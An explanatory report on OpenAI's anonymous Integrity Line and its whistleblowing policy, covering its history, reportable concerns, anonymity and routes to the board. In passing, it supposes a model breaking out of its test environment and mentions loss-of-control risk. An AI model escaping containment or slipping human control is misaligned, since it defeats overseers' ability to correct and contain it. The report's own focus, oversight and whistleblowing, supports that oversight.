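# OpenAI's Integrity Line: how the anonymous hotline was created, what it covers and who receives reports

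## How the Integrity Line came about

People who work for OpenAI can use the Integrity Line 24 hours a day to report misconduct or raise concerns about the safety of the company's AI. They can report in writing or by speaking, and they can stay anonymous. OpenAI sets the rules for the line in its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy. It has published two versions, one in October 2024 and one dated January 12, 2026.

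Under the later version of the policy, OpenAI's Compliance team manages the line and oversees the review of reports (OpenAI, 2026). The company may notify its board's Audit Committee of serious allegations of misconduct. It may take concerns about the safety of its technology to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or instead to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that is not part of the board. In a May 2024 statement that the Office of Senator Warren (2024) later quoted, OpenAI said the SAG reviews reports on what OpenAI's models can do and makes recommendations before deployment.

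Some of these bodies did not exist when OpenAI first promised a hotline, and the company took almost two years to explain publicly how they relate to it.

### The board's announcement of March 2024

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. Four days later, OpenAI decided to rehire them. In December, a special committee of the reshaped board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

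According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the previous board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. The firm found that worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were had not driven the decision, and neither had the company's finances, the speed of its work or what it had told investors, customers and partners. However, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later cited a Reuters report that concerns about commercializing advances too early had played a part.

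The board announced the end of the review on March 8, 2024, the same day OpenAI named three new directors and returned Altman to the board (OpenAI, 2024). Along with the findings, the board announced four changes to the company's governance. It adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict of interest policy, created additional board committees (naming only one, for mission and strategy), and created a "whistleblower hotline", an anonymous resource for all employees and contractors.

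The board announced the hotline together with WilmerHale's findings, but OpenAI did not say the hotline was meant to fix anything WilmerHale found. The published summary contains no finding about whether staff could raise concerns safely, and it does not recommend a hotline. The board also left out most of what someone considering a report would want to know, including when the hotline would open, who would run it and who would read the reports.

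### March or April 2024

OpenAI has given two dates for the start of the Integrity Line. On a web page dated January 12, 2026, OpenAI (2026) writes that it introduced the line in April 2024. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had earlier given March in a letter to five senators on July 31, 2024, as quoted in Warren and Trahan's letter to Altman the following week.

OpenAI may have dated the line from the board's announcement in one text and from the line's opening to staff in the other. This is an inference. OpenAI's web page gives no day in April and does not mention the March date, and an error in one of the two texts would explain the difference equally well.

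The board promised a "whistleblower hotline", a spokesperson referred to an "integrity hotline" in June 2024, and by the end of July the company was using the name "Integrity Line". It is safe to infer that these are the same channel, because the descriptions match and Warren and Trahan treated the line as the hotline without comment.

The discrepancy matters little to someone deciding whether to file a report today, but it would affect a count of reports since the line was introduced, a figure that Warren and Trahan asked for. Both dates are before the public disputes of May and June 2024, so OpenAI did not create the line in response to them.

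### The exit agreements

The first of those disputes was over exit agreements. In mid-May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked some departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticize the company, and had tied those agreements to their equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) explained that a former employee who spoke out could lose shares that had already vested, if OpenAI chose to enforce the terms.

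OpenAI backed down within days. Altman apologized on X, saying he was "genuinely embarrassed". He and other executives then took questions from staff at a meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company wrote to former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It removed the language from its standard exit papers, and Kwon apologized for the distress it had caused.

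OpenAI's public statements don't quite agree on which former employees it released from nondisparagement provisions. In the May statement that Bloomberg reported, OpenAI released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. In August, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had voided the provisions in May for all current and former employees, without mentioning the exception, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reported. A former employee with a mutual provision would therefore have reason to ask which statement applies.

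The exit agreements did not stop anyone from using the Integrity Line, but they made it harder for former employees to speak publicly. This made the internal channel more important and gave staff a reason to doubt the company that ran it. An anonymous line can hide a reporter's name from colleagues, but it does not help an employee who is dissatisfied with the internal response, leaves, and then wants to speak in public.

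### The open letter and OpenAI's answer

On May 28, 2024, five days after the message to former employees, the board formed the SSC, which was a different body from today's committee of the same name. OpenAI (2024) listed four directors as its leaders, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, along with five of its own technical and policy experts. Their first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and send recommendations to the full board. OpenAI did not describe the committee as a place where staff could bring complaints.

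A week later, on June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four still at the company signed anonymously. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), argued that ordinary whistleblower protection falls short because it covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising such risks with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

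The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Two dealt with non-disparagement terms and a culture of open criticism. Another was for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could take concerns to the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Under the fourth, companies should not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but said employees should stay free to go to the public until then.

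Whether a company's internal channel counted as adequate therefore mattered a good deal. OpenAI answered the same day with a statement, which Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) printed in full. A spokesperson said the company had avenues for employees to express concerns, "including an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* also mentioned both. The company also mentioned regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leadership to Bloomberg, whose story was reprinted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

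OpenAI's statement named the hotline and the committee together but did not say that hotline reports went to the committee. The board had announced the hotline in March, before the SSC existed. On the day of the statement, the committee was one week old and the chief executive was a member. The statement also did not address the harder parts of the request. It did not mention a route to regulators or to an independent organization, or former employees using the hotline, and it did not explain how users could verify that the line was anonymous.

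OpenAI told Android Authority that it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements. It added that debate must not endanger the security of its technology, since disclosures could help "bad actors". Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, credited the company for the change but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

### Questions from Congress

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to investigate the company's past non-disclosure agreements, including its exit agreements, Reuters reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged, among other things, that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential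 information to federal authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI on August 1 with a similar concern that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators.

By then, five other senators had asked about the reporting channels. In their letter of July 22 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), they noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to forbid retaliation and to give whistleblowers a reporting channel. They asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself and, if so, "to whom those channels report".

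Kwon replied in a letter dated July 31. According to NDTV, the letter said that OpenAI was committed to safety and that employees had ways to raise concerns. In a passage quoted by Warren and Trahan, Kwon wrote that OpenAI personnel could use the Integrity Line anonymously to raise concerns "including about AI safety and/or violations of applicable law and policy". The quoted passage does not identify who would receive these reports. Warren and Trahan also quoted Kwon as writing that the Employee Handbook set out several ways to raise issues, prohibited retaliation and made clear that employees could go to government agencies. They asked for copies of the handbook and figures on the line's use.

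### From three pages to thirteen

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The three-page document is marked "v.10.2024". Some written policy must have existed earlier, because the company's spokesperson had cited its protections in August, but outsiders could not read the rules until October.

Part of the senators' question now had a public answer. OpenAI (2024) wrote that certain categories of concern went directly to the Audit Committee, which the company had reportedly set up after Altman's return. Questions about the policy went to the Legal team. The document does not mention the SSC, although by then it had become a more plausible destination for a safety report. On September 16, OpenAI had announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor at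 Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was not on the new list of members, and the committee gained authority, along with the full board, to delay the release of a model. The 2024 policy does not mention a Compliance team either. OpenAI announced the appointment of Scott Schools as chief compliance officer on October 22 (OpenAI, 2024).

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, says OpenAI was the first developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to release its internal whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the release as following the widely discussed concerns about non-disparagement agreements. The connection AIWI draws is plausible because the release came after five months of bad press, a complaint to the SEC and letters from eight members of Congress, and because the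 policy answers the central accusation by stating that staff may go to regulators. On its own web page, however, OpenAI does not mention the exit agreements and says it has the policy because rigorous debate is essential to making AI safe.

The January 12, 2026 version is thirteen pages long. It adds formal definitions, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and an appendix of country-specific rules. It is also the first published version in which OpenAI names the SAG and the SSC as possible recipients of safety concerns. The company had mentioned the hotline and the SSC together nineteen months earlier.

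It is hard to say which of several pressures led OpenAI to revise the policy. AIWI had evaluated the three-page version and sent its criticisms to OpenAI's leadership, but AIWI reports that the company replied that a revision was already under way. New laws may also have prompted the change. The Information noted that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California statute on frontier AI, require whistleblower protections at AI companies, and that OpenAI was among the companies that had lobbied against laws containing them. In the revised policy, OpenAI refers staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for breaches of the state law. The policy's contents page lists a "Revision History", which might have explained some of this, but the published copy has no such section.

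## What can be reported, by whom and through which channel

### Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns

In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI divides reports into Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

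OpenAI lists twelve kinds of Misconduct, most of which would be familiar at any large company. They include getting around accounting controls, bribery, undisclosed conflicts of interest, improper access to systems, misuse of customer data, harassment and retaliation. One kind is specific to an AI developer and covers breaches of law on the safe development, testing or use of AI, as well as intentional breaches of OpenAI's own policies on those subjects. Misconduct by suppliers and partners also counts. The list is not exhaustive, and OpenAI asks people who are unsure whether something counts to report it anyway.

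Some entries on the list could apply to the person making the report. Misconduct includes leaking to the media and using communication channels that the company has not approved. It also includes taking OpenAI's documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". OpenAI does not explain when that exception applies, so copying files home to support a report is a risk that an employee should discuss with a lawyer first.

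For AI Safety Concerns, OpenAI gives seven examples:

- noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks from its models
- harmful answers from a model, whether unsafe, biased or misleading
- product features that people could use to commit fraud, spread misinformation or invade someone's privacy
- gaps in alignment, in launch processes or in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults)
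- insufficient mitigations for known risks
- new risks from model capabilities
- weaknesses in data governance, monitoring or the safety rules for a rollout

### How the scope changed after 2024

The October 2024 policy had no such category. It listed "AI safety" among possible concerns and defined it as violations of law or company policy in developing, testing or using AI. Objections to the research plan, a product launch or the company's general direction were "concerns about business or policy decisions", which OpenAI referred to the teams responsible for the subject. A researcher who thought a launch was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule might therefore have been referred to the people who had planned it.

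AIWI criticized the 2024 scope as confusing because staff could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation. It thinks the new category only partly solves this. OpenAI still separates safety concerns from mere disagreement, which is one reason for caution. It asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Staff who lose an argument about a launch will probably get further by showing what the decision makers overlooked than by repeating their objection.

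### An example: a skipped safety test

Any employee can raise a suspected violation of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) through the Raising Concerns Policy. The framework requires every covered model to go through automated tests before deployment, to estimate whether it is capable enough to create a risk of severe harm, for instance by helping with cyberattacks. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a report.

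Suppose a team launches a new frontier model without running the cybersecurity tests. If the team forgot them or wrongly assumed that an older model's results would suffice, the omission is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and appears to count as an AI Safety Concern. If a manager knew the rule and skipped the tests to meet a launch date, the omission is an intentional breach of OpenAI policy and appears to count as Misconduct.

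These categories can overlap, however. An intentional breach is still noncompliance with the framework, so it fits both. Even a careless omission would be Misconduct if it broke the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI promises similar tests in its framework under that law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the omission could be illegal.

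An engineer may notice that the results are missing without knowing why. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI limits access to highly sensitive information. A summary might confirm that the results are missing, but it would be unlikely to reveal a motive. It is also possible that nobody broke the rule, since minor updates usually fall outside the framework unless the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly. The SAG decides unclear cases.

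The label matters because OpenAI investigates credible reports of Misconduct but does not regard its review of an AI Safety Concern as a formal investigation. This fits poorly with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promised to "track and appropriately investigate" reported noncompliance. The policy does not require the reporter to decide which label applies, and the Integrity Line accepts both kinds of report. The engineer could state which tests are missing and for which model, then separately describe any evidence that someone skipped them on purpose.

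### Who can report

The 2026 policy applies to OpenAI Personnel, which means employees, agents, interns, the extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to the company. In 2024 the term meant officers, employees and extended workers.

OpenAI tells extended workers, who have a primary employer other than OpenAI, to report a concern to that employer first if it does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. For example, a contractor who sees a colleague from the same agency falsify expenses should tell the agency first, but can go straight to OpenAI if an OpenAI manager took part.

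It is less clear what a contractor should do about a dangerous model. The instruction is in a footnote to the rules on Misconduct, and OpenAI does not repeat it for AI Safety Concerns. It probably does not apply to them, but the footnote refers simply to "concerns", which could include them.

The policy's general definition does not include former employees, but its EU appendix covers more people. Where EU whistleblower law requires it, OpenAI extends the policy's protections to former employees, job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers and people who help a reporter, among others. The appendix applies in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees, so a former employee there may have protection under the policy that a former employee in San Francisco lacks.

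### What good faith requires

Good faith means a reasonable belief that Misconduct may have occurred, or that an AI Safety Concern needs more attention, whether or not the belief turns out to be correct. The engineer in the example would meet this standard if the belief was reasonable at the time, even if the SAG had properly decided that the model needed no tests. The definition does not mention motive, so a grudge against a manager would not by itself mean that a report was made in bad faith.

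OpenAI does not protect bad-faith reports, meaning those that the person reporting knows to be false or misleading. Purely interpersonal issues, such as two colleagues disliking each other, do not count as Misconduct unless they involve a breach of law or policy. Bullying is on OpenAI's list of Misconduct. The ban on Retaliation also protects people who help someone else report, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct.

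### Choosing a channel inside the company

OpenAI offers more routes for Misconduct than for AI Safety Concerns.

| Channel | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | Encouraged where possible | OpenAI's preferred route |
| Manager | Yes; extended workers can use their OpenAI contact | Not named separately |
| HR, Legal or Global Security Investigations | Yes | Not named separately |
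| Compliance | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity Line | Yes, with the option of anonymity | Yes, with the option of anonymity |
| Outside authority | Yes, without telling OpenAI first | Yes, without telling OpenAI first |

People can report Misconduct through whichever channel they find most comfortable. For safety matters, OpenAI prefers normal business discussion because judging them can be "a high context endeavor". For example, a short anonymous note about weak mitigations may be hard to assess without knowing the model and the launch plan. But open discussion also reveals who is worried, often to the people whose work is in question.

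OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion has not resolved, but it does not require them to try discussion first. It writes that they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line "at any time", and feeling uncomfortable with the normal channels is reason enough.

On its web page about the policy, OpenAI presents the Integrity Line as an alternative for employees who would rather not go through their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. This is misleading about Compliance, which manages the line and therefore receives reports made through it, even when the reporter withholds their name.

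AIWI recommends getting independent legal advice before escalating a high-stakes concern. Whistleblowers who report only inside the company can lose some legal protection. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provisions of Dodd-Frank, a federal financial law, do not cover people who report internally without also going to the SEC. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues showing that the whistleblower had reported internally in more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous, because it would be just as high if most whistleblowers start with their employer.

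### Going outside the company

OpenAI encourages staff to use its internal channels but tells them they are always free to report to an outside authority. They do not have to notify the company first, and the ban on retaliation applies if they act in good faith. This policy addresses the allegation, made to the SEC in 2024, that staff needed OpenAI's consent before making such reports.

The 2024 policy allowed reports to the SEC, to the federal agencies for employment discrimination and labor relations, and to any other agency that enforces laws. In 2026 OpenAI added Congress and bodies with legal authority to receive reports. It also names the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting "potentially catastrophic safety issues". This matters for AI safety because a serious risk may not break any law that a federal agency enforces.

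Journalists and nonprofit groups do not count as outside authorities. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets. The company justifies this by citing the importance of its technology to US national security. Legally protected disclosures are exempt, so an employee should still be able to take confidential material to a regulator where the law protects this.

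The EU appendix describes a narrow protection for going public. EU law may protect a disclosure to the media or a civil society group in these circumstances:

- the person has already reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit
- the person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest
- the person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy evidence

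OpenAI warns that the law may not protect public disclosure in other cases. The general part of the policy contains no equivalent for staff elsewhere.

### OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute

OpenAI has also described its policy in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and the survey is meant to fill gaps in what the companies publish. Five companies answered it for the December 2025 edition, which used evidence up to November 8. The October 2024 policy was then in force, so OpenAI's answers can be compared with the text.

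Question 4 asked which concerns the policy "explicitly" covered. In the answers released by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI selected four of the five options: breaches of law; breaches of its public safety framework; credible safety concerns that may not violate a specific policy, "including loss-of-control scenarios"; and pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns. It did not select the fifth, which was misleading outsiders such as regulators about AI capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected all five.

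The 2024 text supports OpenAI's answers on law and, through its reference to company policies, on the safety framework. It does not mention loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It also does not mention pressure to suppress concerns, although it forbids retaliation against people who raise them. The list of examples was open-ended, so OpenAI might well have accepted such reports. But the question was about explicit coverage, and on these two points OpenAI claimed more than its published policy contained.

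OpenAI gave the same four answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the revised policy supports them better. The policy still does not name loss of control, but this plainly fits its category for technology that could harm society. The new definition of Retaliation also includes adverse action meant to discourage people from raising concerns.

OpenAI answered question 5 by saying that it protects people who report in good faith without requiring certainty, which matches the 2024 text. For question 6, about whom it protects from retaliation, it selected only current employees and contractors, leaving out former employees, research collaborators, suppliers and people who assist whistleblowers. That selection is narrower than the 2024 promise not to tolerate retaliation against "anyone" who raises a concern in good faith. In 2026 OpenAI added all of the omitted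 groups except former employees.

In response to Question 8, on limits for former employees and contractors, OpenAI said that some channels, such as an employee's current HR representative, are available only to current staff. It applied this limit to former employees in the December round, but to contractors in the July round published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The December answer implies that former employees can use at least some channels, but OpenAI did not list them among the people it protects. Former employees may therefore be able to file a report without being protected under the policy.

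OpenAI's answer and the text supporting it differ most on question 10, about disclosure to external parties such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "Full", the broadest protection available, but its supporting note mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws. Question 11 asked companies that chose "Limited" to name their conditions, so OpenAI skipped it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, chose "Limited" and named reporting to a competent regulator, which is close to what OpenAI's note describes. OpenAI repeated its answer and note in 2026. That year, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for the scope of its policy, but 5 out of 10 for protecting people who go to the media responsibly after other channels fail or when the public is in imminent danger.

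## What happens after a report is filed

### Who runs the line

OpenAI's Compliance team manages the line. Under the company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the team tracks each report, consults people who know the subject, helps make sure they consider the report in good time, and tells the person who filed it about the outcome "to the extent appropriate".

OpenAI's Integrity Line very probably runs on software from EQS Group, which makes products for compliance and investor relations departments. OpenAI does not name its provider in either published policy, but the reporting site is on an outside domain, integrityline.com, whose main site advertises EQS software. There, EQS describes a whistleblowing hotline with the same name in *EQS Integrity Line* and the hotline's data protection in *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline*.

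EQS hosts the reporting software, but the customer's own staff handle the cases and decide which colleagues can open them. Customers can also use AI tools to sort reports by type and severity, according to EQS Group's *Give your people a safe way to speak up*. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it uses these tools or who besides Compliance can open a case. It is also unclear where OpenAI's reports are stored, because EQS promises hosting only in Germany on one of its sites and a choice of three world regions on the other.

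### What anonymity covers

OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity" when someone reports anonymously. EQS says its platform does not keep the reporter's IP address, device fingerprint (a profile of the device's settings) or other metadata that could identify someone. If that is true of OpenAI's line, the company could not get these details even by asking its provider.

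However, EQS is describing its product in general, and it has an interest in customers believing the claim. It says that outside auditors regularly check its security and that it is certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. This is some reassurance about EQS, but it does not show how OpenAI has set up its own line.

Neither company's assurance covers the reporter's device. Employers can often see which websites staff visit on a work laptop or an office network, so OpenAI could have a record that someone opened the reporting site even if the site keeps none. The 2026 policy also contains an internal shortcut to the line, and such shortcuts usually work only on a company's own network. Someone worried about these records could use the public address on a personal device instead.

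OpenAI can use the line to send an anonymous reporter questions or ask for a meeting, and the reporter can refuse. EQS describes a secure mailbox where reporters can reply, share documents and check on their case without giving a name. An anonymous reporter should keep checking for messages, because OpenAI may have no other way to reach them and warns that it might be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

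People who give their names get confidentiality, which is weaker protection than anonymity. OpenAI shares what they report, including the names of those involved, with a limited number of people who need to know.

The policy's country appendix changes these rules in some places:

- In Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment. It promises to do so only when necessary and to keep the information confidential, but does not explain what happens if an anonymous reporter refuses.
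- In the United Arab Emirates, the law may require OpenAI to reveal a reporter's identity to the authorities during an official investigation.
- In the EU, OpenAI needs the reporter's explicit consent to reveal their identity beyond authorized personnel, unless the law requires disclosure.

In its 2025 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said its policy combined technical protections for anonymous reporters with confidentiality for everyone else. The policy at the time offered anonymity and confidentiality but described no technical protections. OpenAI added the statement about metadata in 2026.

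### How a report can identify its author

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) banned staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who had used the line anonymously. The 2026 policy does not contain this ban. OpenAI may have kept it in an internal document, or may consider its ban on Retaliation sufficient. But Retaliation requires an adverse action, so a manager who only tries to work out who filed a report might not be breaking the published policy.

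The manager could identify the reporter without metadata. In the earlier example, an engineer notices that a new model launched without its cybersecurity tests. If only five people could have known that the results were missing, the manager can narrow the search to them. If the engineer asked for a summary of the test results on Monday and the report arrived on Tuesday, there may be only one plausible author. The engineer's writing style, or their name in an attached file's properties, could also give them away. If the report is spoken, someone might recognize the voice, and OpenAI does not explain whether investigators hear a recording or read a transcript.

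An engineer who has already complained in a meeting about the missing tests will be the obvious suspect when the company receives an anonymous report about the same problem. Someone who expects to need anonymity may want to consider this before speaking up in the meeting.

Leaving out every revealing detail could make the report too vague to investigate. A sensible compromise would be to start with facts that many colleagues know, such as the name of the model and the missing test, and wait for questions before deciding whether to add anything that only a few people could know. The consent rule in the EU appendix also covers information from which others could "indirectly" deduce a reporter's identity, but the general part of the policy has no such provision.

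### How OpenAI handles Misconduct

OpenAI divides its handling of Misconduct into seven steps. The table applies them to a report filed on Monday, March 2, 2026.

| Step | What OpenAI says it does | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Aims to confirm receipt within two business days | March 4 |
| Assign | Checks for conflicts of interest, then sends the report to a team | None |
| Find facts | Gathers documents and interviews the people involved | None |
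| Analyze | Tries to determine whether someone broke the law or a policy | None |
| Align | Discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with a manager | None |
| Close | Tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue, and gives an update within 30 days of the report | Update by April 1; no deadline for closing |
| Check | For some types of case, may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing it | May 1 to May 16, if the case closed on April 1 |

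OpenAI owes the reporter an update by April 1, but it could write only that the investigation is continuing. It also allows itself to miss the date in "extenuating circumstances". If the case took until June 1, the final check would fall between July 1 and July 16. That check is optional and meant for cases such as Retaliation, discrimination and harassment, where the reporter may need support or may have suffered reprisals. An engineer who reported a deliberately skipped test might not get one, but OpenAI asks anyone who experiences Retaliation to tell it at any time.

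The assignment step determines whether a report is investigated. If the report contains a credible allegation that someone broke the law or a policy, Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security usually leads the investigation. OpenAI does not explain who does the conflict check, or who would take over if the report were about the Compliance team.

After establishing the facts, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment" on the outcome. OpenAI does not say who the appropriate manager is or what happens if the manager and the investigator disagree. In its survey answers, it told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function could start and conduct investigations independently, even into senior management, and could hire outside experts without approval. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI promises independent handling but does not set out these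 powers. Even if investigators have them, they would not necessarily be able to decide independently how to act on their findings.

For someone reporting Misconduct anonymously, the 2026 policy is a clear improvement on the 2024 version, which set no timelines. In 2024, OpenAI offered feedback only case by case, and only to people who gave their name and contact details. In 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute, in response to a survey, that it had no specific timelines for acknowledging, updating or resolving reports. The new timelines would fit the survey's "Standard" level, which requires acknowledgement within seven days and updates within 30. The higher levels also require a final outcome within 90 days, which OpenAI has not promised.

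The 2024 policy also asked people making reports not to investigate on their own, because doing so could compromise the company's work. OpenAI dropped this request in 2026, but bypassing access controls to look for evidence would still be Misconduct.

### How OpenAI handles AI Safety Concerns

For an AI Safety Concern, the Compliance team and subject experts instead review whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision in question with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are already involved. Otherwise, they may take it to senior leadership, the SAG or the board's SSC.

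Suppose the SAG recommended launching a model without knowing that its cybersecurity tests were missing. The engineer could show that the decision rested on insufficient information, which is what the reviewers look for. Now suppose the SAG saw a full set of results and judged the risk acceptable, but the engineer thinks this was a serious mistake. The reviewers could find that the right people had made the decision with sufficient information, and stop there without deciding whether the model was safe.

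If they did escalate the second report to the SAG, it would go back to the group whose judgment the engineer was questioning. The SSC would be more independent, but OpenAI does not commit to sending such reports there.

OpenAI describes this process as a way to gather input for better safety decisions, not as a formal investigation, and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. Compliance promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but specific deadlines appear only under Misconduct. For example, if an employee reports weak safeguards on March 2, OpenAI does not promise to acknowledge the report on March 4 or provide an update by April 1. This gap is significant because a warning about an upcoming launch may be useful only if someone reads it before the launch.

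The conflict check also appears only under Misconduct. The expert who knows a model best may have helped build it, and may also be the most likely to recognize who wrote the report. OpenAI may well avoid choosing such experts in practice, but it has not published a rule against it.

OpenAI's survey answers suggest that a technical safety report would normally go to colleagues of the person who filed it. In both 2025 editions, OpenAI said that the whistleblowing function could consult the company's own AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. It did not select the options for having AI experts within the function, standing agreements with outside consultants, or a budget to hire outside AI experts without management approval. This last omission seems inconsistent with its claim that the function can engage "external expertise without approval", though OpenAI may have had lawyers or forensic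 accountants in mind.

Some safety reports might also start a process outside the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company detects potential AI safety incidents. Its incident response plan then calls for staff to judge the severity, investigate the root cause and contain the problem. If an engineer reports that a model broke out of its test environment, OpenAI might therefore investigate under that plan, even though the policy's own review is not an investigation. But the framework does not mention the Integrity Line, and the policy does not mention the incident plan, so it is unclear whether Compliance would pass such a report on. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also had a framework for reporting model misalignment, under which it tracks, investigates and publishes cases of unexpected or concerning model behavior.

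### The two routes to the board

OpenAI decides whether to refer a Misconduct report to the Audit Committee and whether to refer an AI Safety Concern to the SSC. The policy sets no threshold at which the company must do so, and it describes no way for a reporter to send a report directly to either committee.

The wording was firmer in 2024, when certain categories of concern went directly to the Audit Committee. OpenAI did not publish the categories, but a rule based on categories leaves less to the judgment of the person handling the report. On its January 2026 web page about the policy, OpenAI says only that it may share "certain issues" with the Audit Committee. The page does not mention the SSC, so someone who read only the page would not learn that a safety concern could reach the board by another route.

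The two committees probably belong to different boards. Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, but it oversees safety and security at both organizations. OpenAI Group must have its own Audit & Risk committee of independent directors, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring. This is probably what the policy calls the Audit Committee. If so, Altman should not be on it, because OpenAI does not count its chief executive as an independent director. That would matter to anyone reporting Altman or another senior executive. However, the boards are only partly separate, because most directors serve on both.

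When OpenAI made the SSC independent in September 2024, its four members were Zico Kolter, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (Fortune, 2024). The committee still had four members in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed in its announcement that Kolter was still chair but did not list the other members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have all stayed, the committee now has five members. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A safety report that reached the committee would therefore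 have at least one reader with technical experience and a declared concern about the subject.

The committee has used its power over releases. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the SSC had formally requested two delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. The group could not establish when or why this happened, so it is unknown whether staff concerns played any part. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and notes that the SSC's members are all part-time. The members probably rely heavily on OpenAI's employees to bring problems to them, which makes Compliance's decision about whether to escalate a report more important.

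In the 2025 surveys, OpenAI described a closer connection between people who file reports and the board. It said the board or its Audit Committee shared primary responsibility for the whistleblowing function with Compliance or Legal and HR. It also selected "board member or board committee" as a possible recipient of reports under the policy, along with the chief compliance or risk officer, Legal, HR, an independent third party and a public authority.

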